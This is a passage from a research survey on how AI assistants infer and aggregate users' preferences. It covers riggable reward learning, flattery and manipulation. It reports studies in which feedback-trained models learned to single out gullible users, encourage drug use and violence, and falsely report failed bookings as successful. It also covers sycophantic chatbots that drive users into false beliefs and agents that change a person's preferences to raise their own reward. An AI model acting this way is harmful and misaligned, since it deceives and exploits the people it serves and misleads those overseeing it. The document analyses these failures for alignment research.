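They describe a training method that achieves this. The model acts, and its action is kept. An expert who knows the hidden facts then shows what they would have done at the same point, and the less likely the model considered the expert's action, the larger its penalty. Recordings of experts are not enough, because once the model departs from a recording, the rest of it no longer shows what would have happened. A different recording that begins with the model's action may involve different hidden facts. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues considered learning from recordings alone an open problem.

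Post-training may have part of the same effect, since the model often trains on its own replies. Douglas and colleagues tested this with a game in which a player sets 15 switches to open a padlock. Ten positions of the code were the same in every game. The other five were random, and only the experts in the training data knew them. Because those experts never set a switch wrongly, a model trained on their games predicted that the lock would open once it had set the last five switches, even though it had guessed them. When the model trained further on its own games, with failures labelled as failures, a measure of this false confidence fell from 1.39 to 0.18.

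The model mostly stopped treating its guesses as facts, but its success at finding the code hardly changed, going from 16.3% to 17.1%. An assistant that has unlearned this error will likewise still need to ask the user for information it lacks. Douglas and colleagues tested only small models on simple games and left full-scale language models to later work.

### What chat models do with their own replies

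More recent evidence suggests that speaker labels and current post-training don't stop models from relying too much on their earlier replies. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, gave GPT-5.2 real conversations and had it write new replies. A second model flagged 104 of the 729 replies (14.3%) because something from an earlier assistant turn had carried over wrongly. In the most common kind of flagged reply, the model kept to the content or style of an earlier reply after the user had tried to correct it or added details. For instance, when a user asked a smaller model to reflect on a piece of code, it wrote another version of the code.

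The researchers then replaced the earlier assistant turns with unrelated text of the same length. None of the 96 flagged cases they retested recurred. An error cannot carry over from text that has been removed, so this mainly rules out prompt length as the cause. In one case, GPT-5.2 apologised for the unrelated text as if it had written it, which suggests that it treats whatever appears in the assistant's turns as its own.

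This looks like the behaviour that Ortega and colleagues predicted, but it doesn't prove that the mechanism is the same. Huang and colleagues didn't measure what the model inferred about the user, and copying earlier text would produce many of the same errors. The earlier turns were also logged replies from the original conversations, not GPT-5.2's own. A more direct test would have a model write for a novice without any evidence that the user is one, then check whether the probability it assigns to "novice" had risen.

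Deleting the assistant's earlier replies from the prompt recovered part of the accuracy that models lose when users reveal a mathematical problem a piece at a time. In ordinary conversations, it reduced the quality of replies only modestly. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often gave results that a model judged at least as good as those from keeping the full text.

However, deletion removes more than the intervention formula does. The formula drops $P(a\mid\theta)$, the false evidence from the assistant's own choice, but keeps the action in $P(o\mid\theta,a)$, because the assistant must remember what it wrote to understand the response. When the user writes "The second one is not working", only the previous reply shows what the second one was.

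The formula also assumes that the hidden fact was settled before the assistant acted. Ortega and colleagues point out that if the action came first and determined the fact, the model would be right to infer the fact from its own action. The assumption holds for the prize's location, which the model's choice of box does not affect, but a user's skill as a baker may well depend on what the assistant has been explaining.

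## When the assistant changes the user it is inferring

The fourth premise of the substitution claim is that the assistant's influence on the user does not corrupt the inference. This premise can fail because the influence gives the assistant a false belief about what the user wants, or because it changes the user until a false belief becomes true.

### Mistakes, persuasion and manipulation

Suppose the woman who wants help replying to her father would rather he didn't move in with her. If the assistant wrongly infers that she wants him to and drafts a warm invitation, her wishes haven't changed and she can delete the draft. If it tells her truthfully what a live-in carer would cost and she changes her mind, it has persuaded her with a reason she can check. But if it never mentions carers or stairlifts because users give higher ratings to conversations that end in a happy family decision,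 it is manipulating her.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes manipulation along four axes: whether the system has an incentive to change people's behaviour, whether it intends to, whether the influence is covert, and whether the influence does harm. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) warns against tying manipulation too closely to covertness, because a guilt trip can work on someone who sees what is happening. An assistant would be guilt-tripping the woman openly if it told her that a good daughter wouldn't hesitate.

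The incentive matters most for Premise 4, because it determines whether the influence consistently pushes users in some direction. A workable definition of manipulation is influence on a user that raises the assistant's own score and works through concealment, falsehood or pressure. This leaves out intent, which is hard to establish in a language model.

### What each kind of assistant stands to gain

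The original assistance game keeps $\theta$ fixed. If the kitchen robot talked a tea drinker into enjoying coffee, each cup of coffee would still score −5 under the original preference for tea, so the robot would gain nothing from the change.

A pure predictor learns from documents that already exist. Its predictions during training cannot affect what the writers did next, so training cannot reward it for having any effect on a reader. But people write sales letters, scam emails and pleas to departing lovers, and a good predictor will continue such texts in the same manner. If friends on the internet mostly agree with one another, it will tend to agree with its user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, note that it is still unclear how much of language models' flattery comes from pretraining data and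 how much from later training.

A model trained on approval can score higher by changing what the user likes. Suppose the kitchen robot earns a point each morning the person approves of the drink. Tea is easy to spoil, so a tea drinker approves of the robot's tea on 70% of mornings. The same person approves of its coffee on only 30% of the first ten mornings, but then acquires the taste and approves on 95%. Over 20 mornings, tea earns 14 points and coffee 12.5. Over 100 mornings, tea earns 70 points and coffee 88.5, so the robot scores higher by turning the tea drinker into a coffee drinker. More accurate inference about the person would not prevent this, and would help the robot predict how long the change will take.

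Developers usually score single replies or short conversations, so training does little to reward a model for changing a user's tastes over months. It can still reward flattery, because flattery gets immediate approval.

### Learning that the learner can steer

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their goal while already pursuing it. In its example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts whichever goal the parent names. The child can expect a reward of 10 if the goal is to become a banker and 1 if it is to become a doctor, because becoming a banker is easier.

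Formally, a learning process assigns a probability $P(R\mid h)$ to each reward function $R$ after a complete history $h$ of actions and observations. It is *unriggable* if its expected result,

$$\sum_{h}P(h\mid\pi)\sum_{R}P(R\mid h)\,R,$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$ the learner might follow, and if this stays true from any point partway through. Otherwise it is *riggable*.

If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child chooses the goal by choosing whom to ask. If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, each goal has a probability of one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But when the parents disagree, the result still depends on whom the child asked. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stricter property. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the correct reward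 function depends only on facts about the world, which the learner merely discovers. The child's process would be uninfluenceable if the parents always agreed.

Their chess example shows why the stricter property matters. A coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, the agent may choose to swap goals, so that it is rewarded when the other side wins. Whether or not it swaps, its goal is a white win half the time and a black win the other half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps.

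A riggable process can also lead an agent to choose an action that is worse for every goal it might adopt. Suppose the child loses 1 point by asking the mother. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 point available after asking the father. But the child already knew what both parents would say, so losing a point to hear the mother's answer leaves the child worse off both as a future banker and as a future doctor.

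The proposed remedy is to learn a *counterfactual*, which is what the answer would have been if the agent had behaved in some fixed way. For example, an agent told to maximise whatever somebody writes in an envelope an hour from now can write the message itself. If it is instead told to maximise what the person would have written had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope.

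Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid where a simulated agent could visit either parent and collect money or a stethoscope, losing 0.1 reward per step. The counterfactual agent's goal was whatever the mother would say if asked. The table gives each agent's reward by that standard.

| The parents' answers | What the ordinary agent does | Ordinary agent's reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
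|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either answer equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second row, the ordinary agent avoids asking a question because the answer would count against it. As long as it doesn't ask, it counts as undecided and gets half credit for the money.

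### Which term fits a conversation

Armstrong and colleagues were not writing about language models. Whether inference from a conversation is riggable depends on how the assistant interprets the user's answers and what it counts as the user's wish.

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that the daughter wants her father to move in. It could ask a neutral question, which she would answer truthfully, or it could ask, "You'd love to have him with you, wouldn't you?" Suppose all daughters who want their father to move in say yes to the leading question, and so do 40% of those who don't, out of guilt. An assistant that takes answers at face value then has a 70% chance of concluding that she wants him to move in if it asks the leading question, but only a 50% chance if it asks the neutral one. This inference process is riggable, because the assistant's choice of question changes the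 conclusion it can expect to reach. The process is also riggable if the assistant treats its own replies as evidence about the user.

An assistant that knows how guilt affects the answers will do better. After a "yes" to the leading question, it gives a probability of 1 / 1.4, or about 0.71, that she wants him to move in, and after a "no" it gives zero. Weighted by how often each answer occurs, these probabilities average 0.5, the same as with the neutral question. If her wish was settled before the conversation began, this kind of inference is uninfluenceable, and the leading question only makes her answer less informative.

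But perhaps the daughter says yes out of guilt and then comes to like the idea. If the assistant aims to satisfy whatever she wants at the end, the process is riggable even with perfect inference, because what she wants now depends on what the assistant asked. The counterfactual remedy would aim at what she would have wanted without the assistant, which nobody can observe. It would also ignore a change of mind that came from learning what a carer costs.

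Many conversations don't raise this problem. Someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet formula wants the same thing at the end as at the start, so Premise 4 is safe there. The premise is least secure when people ask for advice about what to want or believe. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem for the substitution claim, which is appealing because the assistant keeps adapting to the user.

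A riggable process lets the assistant steer the user but doesn't necessarily give it a reason to. A pure predictor may shift the daughter's wishes without being trained to shift them in any particular direction, but training on approval can teach an assistant to favour one.

### Finding the users who can be exploited

Williams and colleagues tested what training on users' approval can do, using other language models to play all the users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already received safety training. They repeatedly had it talk to the simulated users and trained it on their thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use. In another, the assistant tried to book tickets with a tool that failed, and the users couldn't see the failure.

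When harmful replies could win over all the simulated users, the model learned to give such replies within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use and violence, and told users that failed bookings had succeeded.

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users exploitable. These users' backgrounds suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded it for supporting their harmful wishes. The other users seemed independent and did not reward this. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the model was not told that these users were gullible.

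A calculation shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose 90% of exploitable users and 10% of the others approve of harmful encouragement, while 30% of exploitable users and 80% of the others approve of good advice. Giving everyone good advice gets 79% approval, and encouraging everyone gets less than 12%. Encouraging only the exploitable users and giving the others good advice gets 80.2%. The gain is only about one percentage point, but the model can get it only by inferring which kind of user it is talking to. In the experiment, the assistant made the kind of inference Premise 1 describes, and did it well, but this made it worse for the exploitable users it identified.

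Williams and colleagues point out that a model trained on paid annotators' ratings usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. A model trained on user feedback can use information about the person who will judge its reply, because that person is the user in the conversation.

The researchers tried two main remedies. Mixing in standard safety-training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on tests for flattery and toxic language, so a developer relying on those tests might have thought the problem solved. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training often helped, though no version of the filter was best in every setting. In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from learning to lie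 about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

The researchers designed the users' weaknesses, so the experiment shows what training does when exploitable users exist, not how common they are. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of real users giving feedback like this is enough. They did not test the model on real people, partly because that would raise ethical problems. Harmful behaviour did not increase much when they tried conversations of up to ten turns, which they attribute to unstable training.

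### Approval from real users

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model had become noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning too ready to please. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

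Before the release, a small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reaction. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes an earlier OpenAI post saying the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests looked good. It reported no measurements of how well these changes worked.

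*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a controlled test of this kind of training. Real users were randomly assigned to a baseline chatbot or to one of two versions trained, moderately or more heavily, to win "Love" reactions. Each version received at least a million prompts. The moderately trained version got 9.7% more Love reactions than the baseline, and the more heavily trained one got 28% more. The most visible change was a more positive and bubbly tone, and reactions rose most in emotional conversations such as role-play, relationship support and companionship. The test shows that this training can increase approval from real people, but a cheerful tone isn't manipulation, and many users may simply prefer it.

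Ratings of Anthropic's assistant Claude offer more direct evidence on harmful influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations that could have distorted a user's beliefs about reality, value judgements or actions. Users rated conversations positively more often than average when the potential for distortion was moderate or severe. Where distortion had actually occurred, ratings were above average for distorted beliefs but well below average for distorted value judgements and actions. Perhaps people notice a decision they regret more easily than a false belief. But users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated different replies, so the study cannot show that they liked the harmful influence itself.

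People don't always reward flattery, either. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deserved agreement from inappropriate agreement, where the assistant should have corrected or challenged the user. In three datasets where people judged which of several replies was better, they preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right.

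When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the preference for agreeable replies depended on who was judging. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, the margin in favour of the more agreeable reply was 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, which sampled annotators from five countries to study diverse values, it was −2.3. This weakens the claim that people teach models to flatter because they generally prefer flattery. A model could still learn to flatter in the particular situations where flattery is rewarded, as Williams and colleagues' model did. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest recruiting more representative annotators and rebalancing the data so that the reward for agreeing is not concentrated where users need correcting.

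They also found that information about the user can increase flattery without any further training. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A past conversation with a user persona also raised it, even with a different persona, while a long, generic analytical text slightly lowered it. So part of the effect comes from seeing any personal context, not from inferring what this user is like. The users in this test were artificial. OpenAI saw memory of past chats worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it does so broadly.

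### A flatterer and an ideal reasoner

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) tested whether sensible users would see through flattery by simulating a user who updates perfectly by Bayes' rule. They were responding to reports of people who became dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. One organisation had documented almost 300 such cases.

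The simulated user wants to know whether a claim is true, for example that vaccines are safe, and starts with even odds. In each round, she states an opinion drawn at random according to her current belief. The chatbot privately sees two pieces of evidence and reports one. Each piece points towards the truth with probability 0.6 and otherwise points away from it. An impartial chatbot picks a piece at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever most supports the opinion she has just stated, and invents the evidence if necessary. In any given round, the chatbot is sycophantic with probability $\pi$.

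A user who believes the chatbot is impartial multiplies her odds on a claim by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 each time she hears a report in its favour. Starting from even odds, she reaches 99% confidence after hearing twelve more reports for the claim than against it. As she becomes more confident, she states that opinion more often and so hears more support for it.

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of $\pi$ and counted how often the user reached 99% confidence in the false answer. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It was significantly more common even when the chatbot flattered in a tenth of rounds, and happened in half of the conversations when it always flattered. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, without regard to the user's opinion, misled her less often.

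The chatbot in this model correctly identifies the user's stated opinion every time and tries only to please her in the current round. It has no plan to convince her of anything. The false belief results from the repeated exchange, so an assistant can change its user without a long-term incentive to do so.

Chandra and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to stop the chatbot from saying anything false. This reduced the problem, but the chatbot could still choose which true piece of evidence to report. When the user states the false opinion, the chance that at least one of the two true pieces supports it is 1 − 0.6², or 64%. An impartial chatbot would report misleading evidence only 40% of the time.

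The second remedy was to warn the user, who then knew how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies and estimated $\pi$ as the conversation went on. This also helped a great deal, but the false belief remained significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when $\pi$ was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above 0.5, the flattery was easier to detect and the rate fell. When the researchers combined the two remedies, the rate was still significantly above the baseline from $\pi = 0.2$ upwards. A truthful sycophantic chatbot was more effective at misleading the warned user than one that could lie, probably because selected facts leave fewer signs of flattery.

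The simulated user learns about the world only from the chatbot, whereas a real person can ask a doctor or a friend, so the model is a poor guide to how often such spirals happen. It is still good evidence that careless reasoning is not solely to blame, because the simulated user reasons perfectly given what she believes about the chatbot.

### What an assistance game can still hide

These failures might be a reason to use an assistance game instead. Its robot gains nothing by winning approval, so its incentives are better in some cases. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software on a remote machine where error messages are switched off. The installation works half the time. Running an experiment afterwards is worth 1 to the human if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't.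 Without error messages, her best choice is not to run the experiment, for a reward of 0. With them, she can run it only when the installation worked, for an expected reward of 0.5. The ideal assistant therefore switches the messages on, whereas earlier work had shown that RLHF can reward an assistant for hiding them.

But Emmons and colleagues also prove that an assistant that shares the human's goal may have reason to interfere with what she sees. They identify three reasons, all with a fixed $\theta$.

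First, the assistant may know something it cannot tell the human. Suppose she is choosing a software version from a list, and only the assistant knows which versions are compatible with her system. If the assistant can only hide items on the list, it should hide the incompatible ones.

Another reason is to find out what she wants. In one example, the human must choose between two computers that both specialise in ordinary processing, and her choice would reveal only a weak preference between manufacturers. The assistant makes one look like a graphics computer so that her choice reveals a much stronger preference, which the assistant can use when it later chooses for her.

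The third reason is that people make mistakes. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, one of two settings is worth nothing to the human, and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A manual states the exact values, while a summary says only which setting is better. They assume that people choose wrongly more often when the difference in value is small. Someone who reads the summary compares an average value of 4 with 0 and chooses correctly about 98% of the time, for an expected reward of 3.93. Someone who reads the manual will often choose wrongly when the difference is only 1, which lowers the expected reward to 3.86. The assistant should therefore show the human the summary.

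Few people would object to the summary, but many would to the disguised computer. In the second case, the assistant raises its score through a falsehood, so it counts as manipulative under the earlier definition, even though its score is also the human's reward. The definition may also need the harm axis to handle such cases.

Communication removes some of these incentives. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant can freely tell the human what it knows, it never needs to hide things to inform her. If she can also freely tell it what she wants, it doesn't need to disguise her options. The proofs assume that messages take no time or effort and that each side understands the other, which is often untrue in practice. The third incentive can arise even when neither side has private information to share.

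Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can form accurate probabilities despite the interference. She can work out, for example, that the missing versions are incompatible. Users of a chat assistant rarely know its policy that well.

### When the preferences themselves change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop the assumption of a fixed $\theta$ and let it change at every step. The probability of the next state and the next $\theta$ is

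$$T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t),$$

so the assistant's action $a_t$ can change the person as well as the world. Here $\theta$ covers anything that affects how the person judges an outcome, including beliefs and emotions.

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob currently never wants to see them, but once converted he would always want to. He rates the first one −100 and each later one 100. If the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, its best policy is to convert him whenever the interaction lasts at least three steps.

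Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would prevent this, but it can cause other problems. In another example, Derek wants above all to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition will push him to become a poet and remain one, however unhappy he is. So even an assistant scored by a fixed $\theta$ may have reason to change the person, if the change helps bring about what the original $\theta$ values.

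Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what the assistant should maximise.

| What the assistant maximises | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Each moment's reward, judged by the person's preferences at that moment | It can pay to make the person easier to please |
| All rewards, judged by the person's final preferences | Almost any influence is acceptable if the person ends up approving |
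| All rewards, judged by the person's initial preferences | It can lock those preferences in or make the later person miserable |
| All rewards, judged by the preferences the person would have had without the AI | It gives no credit for helping the person improve on them, and can still favour unwanted influence |
| Rewards at the time, provided that preferences develop as they would have without the AI | There may be almost nothing the assistant is allowed to do |
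| Only the immediate reward | Quick forms of influence such as clickbait still pay, and the assistant is less capable |
| All rewards, judged by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and the assistant may still push the person away from it |
| Only policies that every possible version of the person considers at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

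They conclude that each definition either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. Changing how far ahead the assistant plans doesn't solve the problem either. A short horizon rules out slow influence, such as a lasting change in taste, but it can leave the long-term harm of clickbait out of account.

The mathematics also cannot determine which influence is legitimate. If the example used piano lessons that a reluctant child would later be grateful for instead of conspiracy theories, the numbers could be the same, yet many people would approve of the influence.

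Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without having settled such questions. But they note that choosing between one person's earlier and later preferences resembles choosing between the preferences of different people. Even an assistant with a single user may therefore need something like a rule for aggregating preferences, and inferring what the user wants now does not provide one.

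## Several users with conflicting wishes in one conversation

The fifth premise of the substitution claim is that if an assistant serves each user in turn, no conflict between people remains that would need an aggregation rule. A conversation that includes everyone who disagrees, such as a family's group chat or a team's shared workspace, tests this premise most directly. Such conversations often allow only one result, so the assistant cannot serve each person in turn.

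### Doubt about one person and disagreement between two

Suppose Ana and Ben are planning a weekend trip together and both write to the same assistant. They could go to the mountains (plan X), a city (plan Y), or a lakeside town with a few trails and a decent museum (plan Z).

| | Worth to Ana | Worth to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Plan X (mountains) | 10 | 0 |
| Plan Y (city) | 0 | 10 |
| Plan Z (lakeside town) | 7 | 7 |

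An assistant that assumes one person wrote all the messages will be unsure of that person's tastes, because some messages are about trails and others about museums. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.6 to Ana's tastes and 0.4 to Ben's. Plan X then has an expected value of 6, Y of 4 and Z of 7, so the assistant recommends Z. Most people would probably recommend Z to the pair as well, but the assistant chose it by hedging between two guesses about one person.

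Ana sends another message about trails while Ben is at work. If a person with Ana's tastes is twice as likely as one with Ben's to write such a message, the odds rise from 1.5 to 3 and the probability from 0.6 to 0.75. Plan X is now worth 7.5 and Z still 7, so the assistant switches to X, as it would at any probability above 0.7. The assistant has learned nothing new about Ben, but the value of his weekend has dropped from 7 to 0. If Ben had been free to write instead, the probability could have fallen below 0.3, and the assistant would have chosen Y.

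This reasoning would be correct if one person had written all the messages, because more evidence about what that person wants should make the assistant more certain and so more willing to give up the safe option. But when several people are writing, how much each person writes should not determine how much their interests count.

If there were a single author whose tastes the assistant was unsure of, asking "mountains or city?" would let it pick a plan worth 10 instead of 7. But if it asks Ana and Ben, it gets both answers and is no closer to a decision.

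People in groups rarely write equal amounts, and an assistant may not be able to change that. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three did a charity allocation task, some with a language model as facilitator. Groups with a facilitator exchanged more messages, but the extra ones came from the model, and facilitation had little effect on how evenly the members took turns. If each new piece of evidence counts for less, as Bigelow and colleagues found, the assistant's drift towards Ana would slow but not stop.

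### A separate belief about each speaker

The obvious repair is to keep one posterior per speaker. If $M_A$ is the set of messages Ana has sent, the assistant's belief about her is

$$b_A(\theta_A)\;\propto\;P(\theta_A)\prod_{m\in M_A}P(m\mid\theta_A),$$

and its belief about Ben uses only Ben's messages. (This leaves out what each says about the other, which may be informative but isn't impartial.) Ana's extra message now makes the assistant surer of what Ana wants and leaves its belief about Ben alone.

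A language model may well distinguish between the users in a conversation, because pretraining text is full of plays, interviews and forum threads, where predicting the next line depends on knowing who is speaking. In-context inference therefore need not produce an assistant that treats all the users' messages as coming from one person.

But even when both beliefs are exactly right, the assistant has only the table above, and still needs a way to choose a plan. Suppose it gives Ana's interests a weight of $w$ and Ben's $1-w$. Plan X then scores $10w$, Y scores $10(1-w)$ and Z scores 7, so Z wins if $w$ is between 0.3 and 0.7. These are the same formulas as before, with a weight in place of a probability, so the mistake of treating one as the other is easy to overlook. A probability of 0.75 means that the author probably has Ana's tastes, while a weight of 0.75 means that Ana's interests count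 three times as much as Ben's.

With equal weights, both rules from the kitchen example choose Z, which has the highest total and is also best for whoever is worse off. If the lakeside town were worth only 4 to each person, the two rules would disagree, as they did over coffee and tea. Tossing a coin between X and Y would then give each person an expected value of 5, more than 4, but one of them would end up with nothing. Choosing an aggregation rule also involves deciding whether a fair chance makes up for that.

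### Why speakers may exaggerate

In a multi-principal assistance game, a person may gain by misleading the robot, as Ben could with the coffee. Fickinger and colleagues show that uncertainty about people's rewards is not a problem alone, because the robot can maximise the expected sum of those rewards, or the expected value of any other aggregate.

Under the sum rule and the original values, Z wins with 14 against 10. If Ana claims that X is worth 15 to her, X wins instead, and she gets 10 rather than 7. If Ben also claims that Y is worth 15 to him, X and Y tie. A coin toss then gives each of them an expected value of 5, so both are worse off than if they had been honest. Allowing everybody the same total doesn't solve this, because Ana's true values add up to 17 and she can claim that X is worth all 17.

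Two theorems by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, from 1973 and 1978, show how general the problem is. They concern *straightforward* methods of collective choice, in which everyone has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. Fickinger and colleagues apply the theorems to a robot that learns from people's demonstrations. If those people care little about the demonstrations themselves, a straightforward method that doesn't use chance must either limit the robot to two possible outcomes or let one person decide. If the method may use chance, then under a technical condition it must be a lottery over methods that each either allow only two outcomes or let one person choose from a set of lotteries.

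One such method is to draw a name at random and carry out that person's favourite plan. Neither Ana nor Ben gains by lying, and both have the same chance of winning. But the robot never chooses Z, which would give each of them 7, so each can expect only 5.

The theorems show that under any other method, somebody's best strategy will sometimes depend on what the others do. They don't imply that people will lie whenever they can. Ana and Ben may also care about each other, in which case Ben's disappointment lowers the value of X to Ana.

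In a follow-up paper, Fickinger and colleagues mention two ways to avoid the theorems in special cases, both studied by economists: payments between participants and limits on the kinds of preference people can have. As an example of such a limit, suppose three flatmates each have an ideal temperature and are less happy the further the room is from it. A thermostat can then use the middle request, and nobody gains by exaggerating. Fickinger and colleagues doubt that preferences in real robot tasks are usually so orderly, and they don't consider payments further.

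Fickinger and colleagues also show that manipulation isn't too hard to calculate, because a computer can quickly find the best false demonstration, even for whole sequences of actions. They study one common way to learn from several people, which pools their demonstrations and fits a single reward to all of them, much like reading a group chat as the work of one author. The robot then aims for the average of what it has seen. Suppose a thermostat averages two requests, and Ana wants 18 degrees while Ben wants 22. Ben can get 22 by asking for 26. In general, with $N$ people, the best false demonstration is $N$ times what you want minus the sum of what the others demonstrated, or as close to that as you can get.

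In a small grid world, a simulated person did best by being honest with the robot when the other person's tastes overlapped with theirs, and by misleading it when they didn't, which was when the robot most needed accurate information.

Fickinger and colleagues give the real-world example of Tay, a chatbot that learned from the people who wrote to it. Microsoft released it on Twitter in 2016, and within a day pranksters had taught it to make racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues attribute this partly to extreme inputs and partly to extreme numbers of inputs, and deal mainly with extreme inputs. Ana's extra message is a problem of numbers, although she wasn't trying to manipulate anyone.

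### When misleading has a cost

Ana is less likely to mislead the robot if misleading it means giving up something she wants. Fickinger and colleagues study this with a version of the slot-machine problem. Each person knows what every option is worth to them, and takes several turns choosing an option and receiving its value. The robot sees the choices but not the values. It then makes one choice that affects everyone.

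Suppose Ana gets seven turns, and the robot counts the option she chooses most often as her vote. To make it record a vote for Z, she would have to choose Z instead of X at least four times, losing 3 each time, or at least 12 in total. The robot's final choice can't be worth more than 10 to her, so she has no reason to lie. The robot can still choose among more than two options without giving one person all the power. This doesn't contradict Gibbard's theorems, because here the demonstrations matter a great deal to the people giving them.

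The follow-up paper calls such arrangements *collegial*. If person $i$ has reward function $R_i$ and gives demonstration $\tau_i$, and the robot responds with $\tau_R$, the person tries to maximise

$$\beta\,R_i(\tau_i)+\mathbb{E}\big[R_i(\tau_R)\big],$$

where $\beta$ measures how much the demonstration's own consequences matter compared with the robot's action. Let $M$ be the largest possible reward and $g$ the smallest gap between anybody's best option and their next best. If $\beta>M/g$, every method of collective choice is straightforward. (If all rewards are whole numbers, the gap is at least 1, so $\beta>M$ is enough.) For Ana, $M$ is 10 and $g$ is 3, so honesty is always best if $\beta$ is above 3.3. A lie would then cost her more than 10, which is the most she could gain from it.

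Even a smaller $\beta$ helps. Suppose three people vote on three options, with ties broken at random, and each person's values add up to 1. Ana's values become 0.59 for X, 0 for Y and 0.41 for Z. If the other two vote for Y and Z, an honest vote for X produces a three-way tie, worth one third to her on average. A dishonest vote for Z is worth 0.41, so it is the better choice. If she also receives the value of the option she votes for, so that $\beta$ is 1, the honest vote is worth 0.59 + 0.33 = 0.92 and the dishonest one 0.82. With $\beta$ at 1, a person's best vote depends on the others' votes for one ninth of all possible sets of values, down from one third.

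The condition is hard to meet in a chat, where a user can claim to hate cities without having to avoid them. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that the trouble with Tay would not have happened if it had read messages from people's work accounts, where offensive posts have consequences. This is plausible, but using work accounts would also discourage people from writing honestly about things they don't want colleagues to read. In the paper's grid world, the simulated person became honest only when $\beta$ was above about 100, which means the assistant's own actions mattered about a hundredth as much as the person's, too little for it to be of much use.

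Honesty also doesn't guarantee a good choice. If Ana and Ben always choose their favourites, the robot observes only X and Y and never learns that both of them quite like Z. Fickinger and colleagues prove that a robot that watches and then copies one person who always chooses perfectly loses nothing. With several such people, its loss can keep growing in proportion to time, because knowing everyone's favourite doesn't reveal the best compromise. For the substitution claim, this means that the assistant needs to know both what each user most wants and how much each would mind getting something else.

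Their remedy is to let a person's choice of an option take effect only the first time. Ana then has a reason to choose X, then Z, then Y, which shows the robot her full ranking. The robot gives more points to options that people choose earlier, then picks one at random, with better odds for options with more points. It also has a chance of stopping early and picking any option with equal probability. In Ana and Ben's case, this procedure would choose Z only about 30% of the time. A ranking doesn't show whether the second choice is worth 7 or 1, so the robot can't tell that Z is a good compromise. A language model may have an advantage here, because Ana can write that she would be nearly as happy by the lake. But she gives up nothing by writing it, so the incentive to exaggerate returns.

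### Weights that shift with beliefs

The single-author assistant went wrong by changing the weights on Ana and Ben as messages came in. But according to a well-known argument, weights should sometimes change with evidence. The argument starts from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about *Pareto-optimal* policies, which are those where nobody can do better under another policy without somebody else doing worse. If everyone has the same beliefs about what each policy would lead to, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities, with fixed weights.

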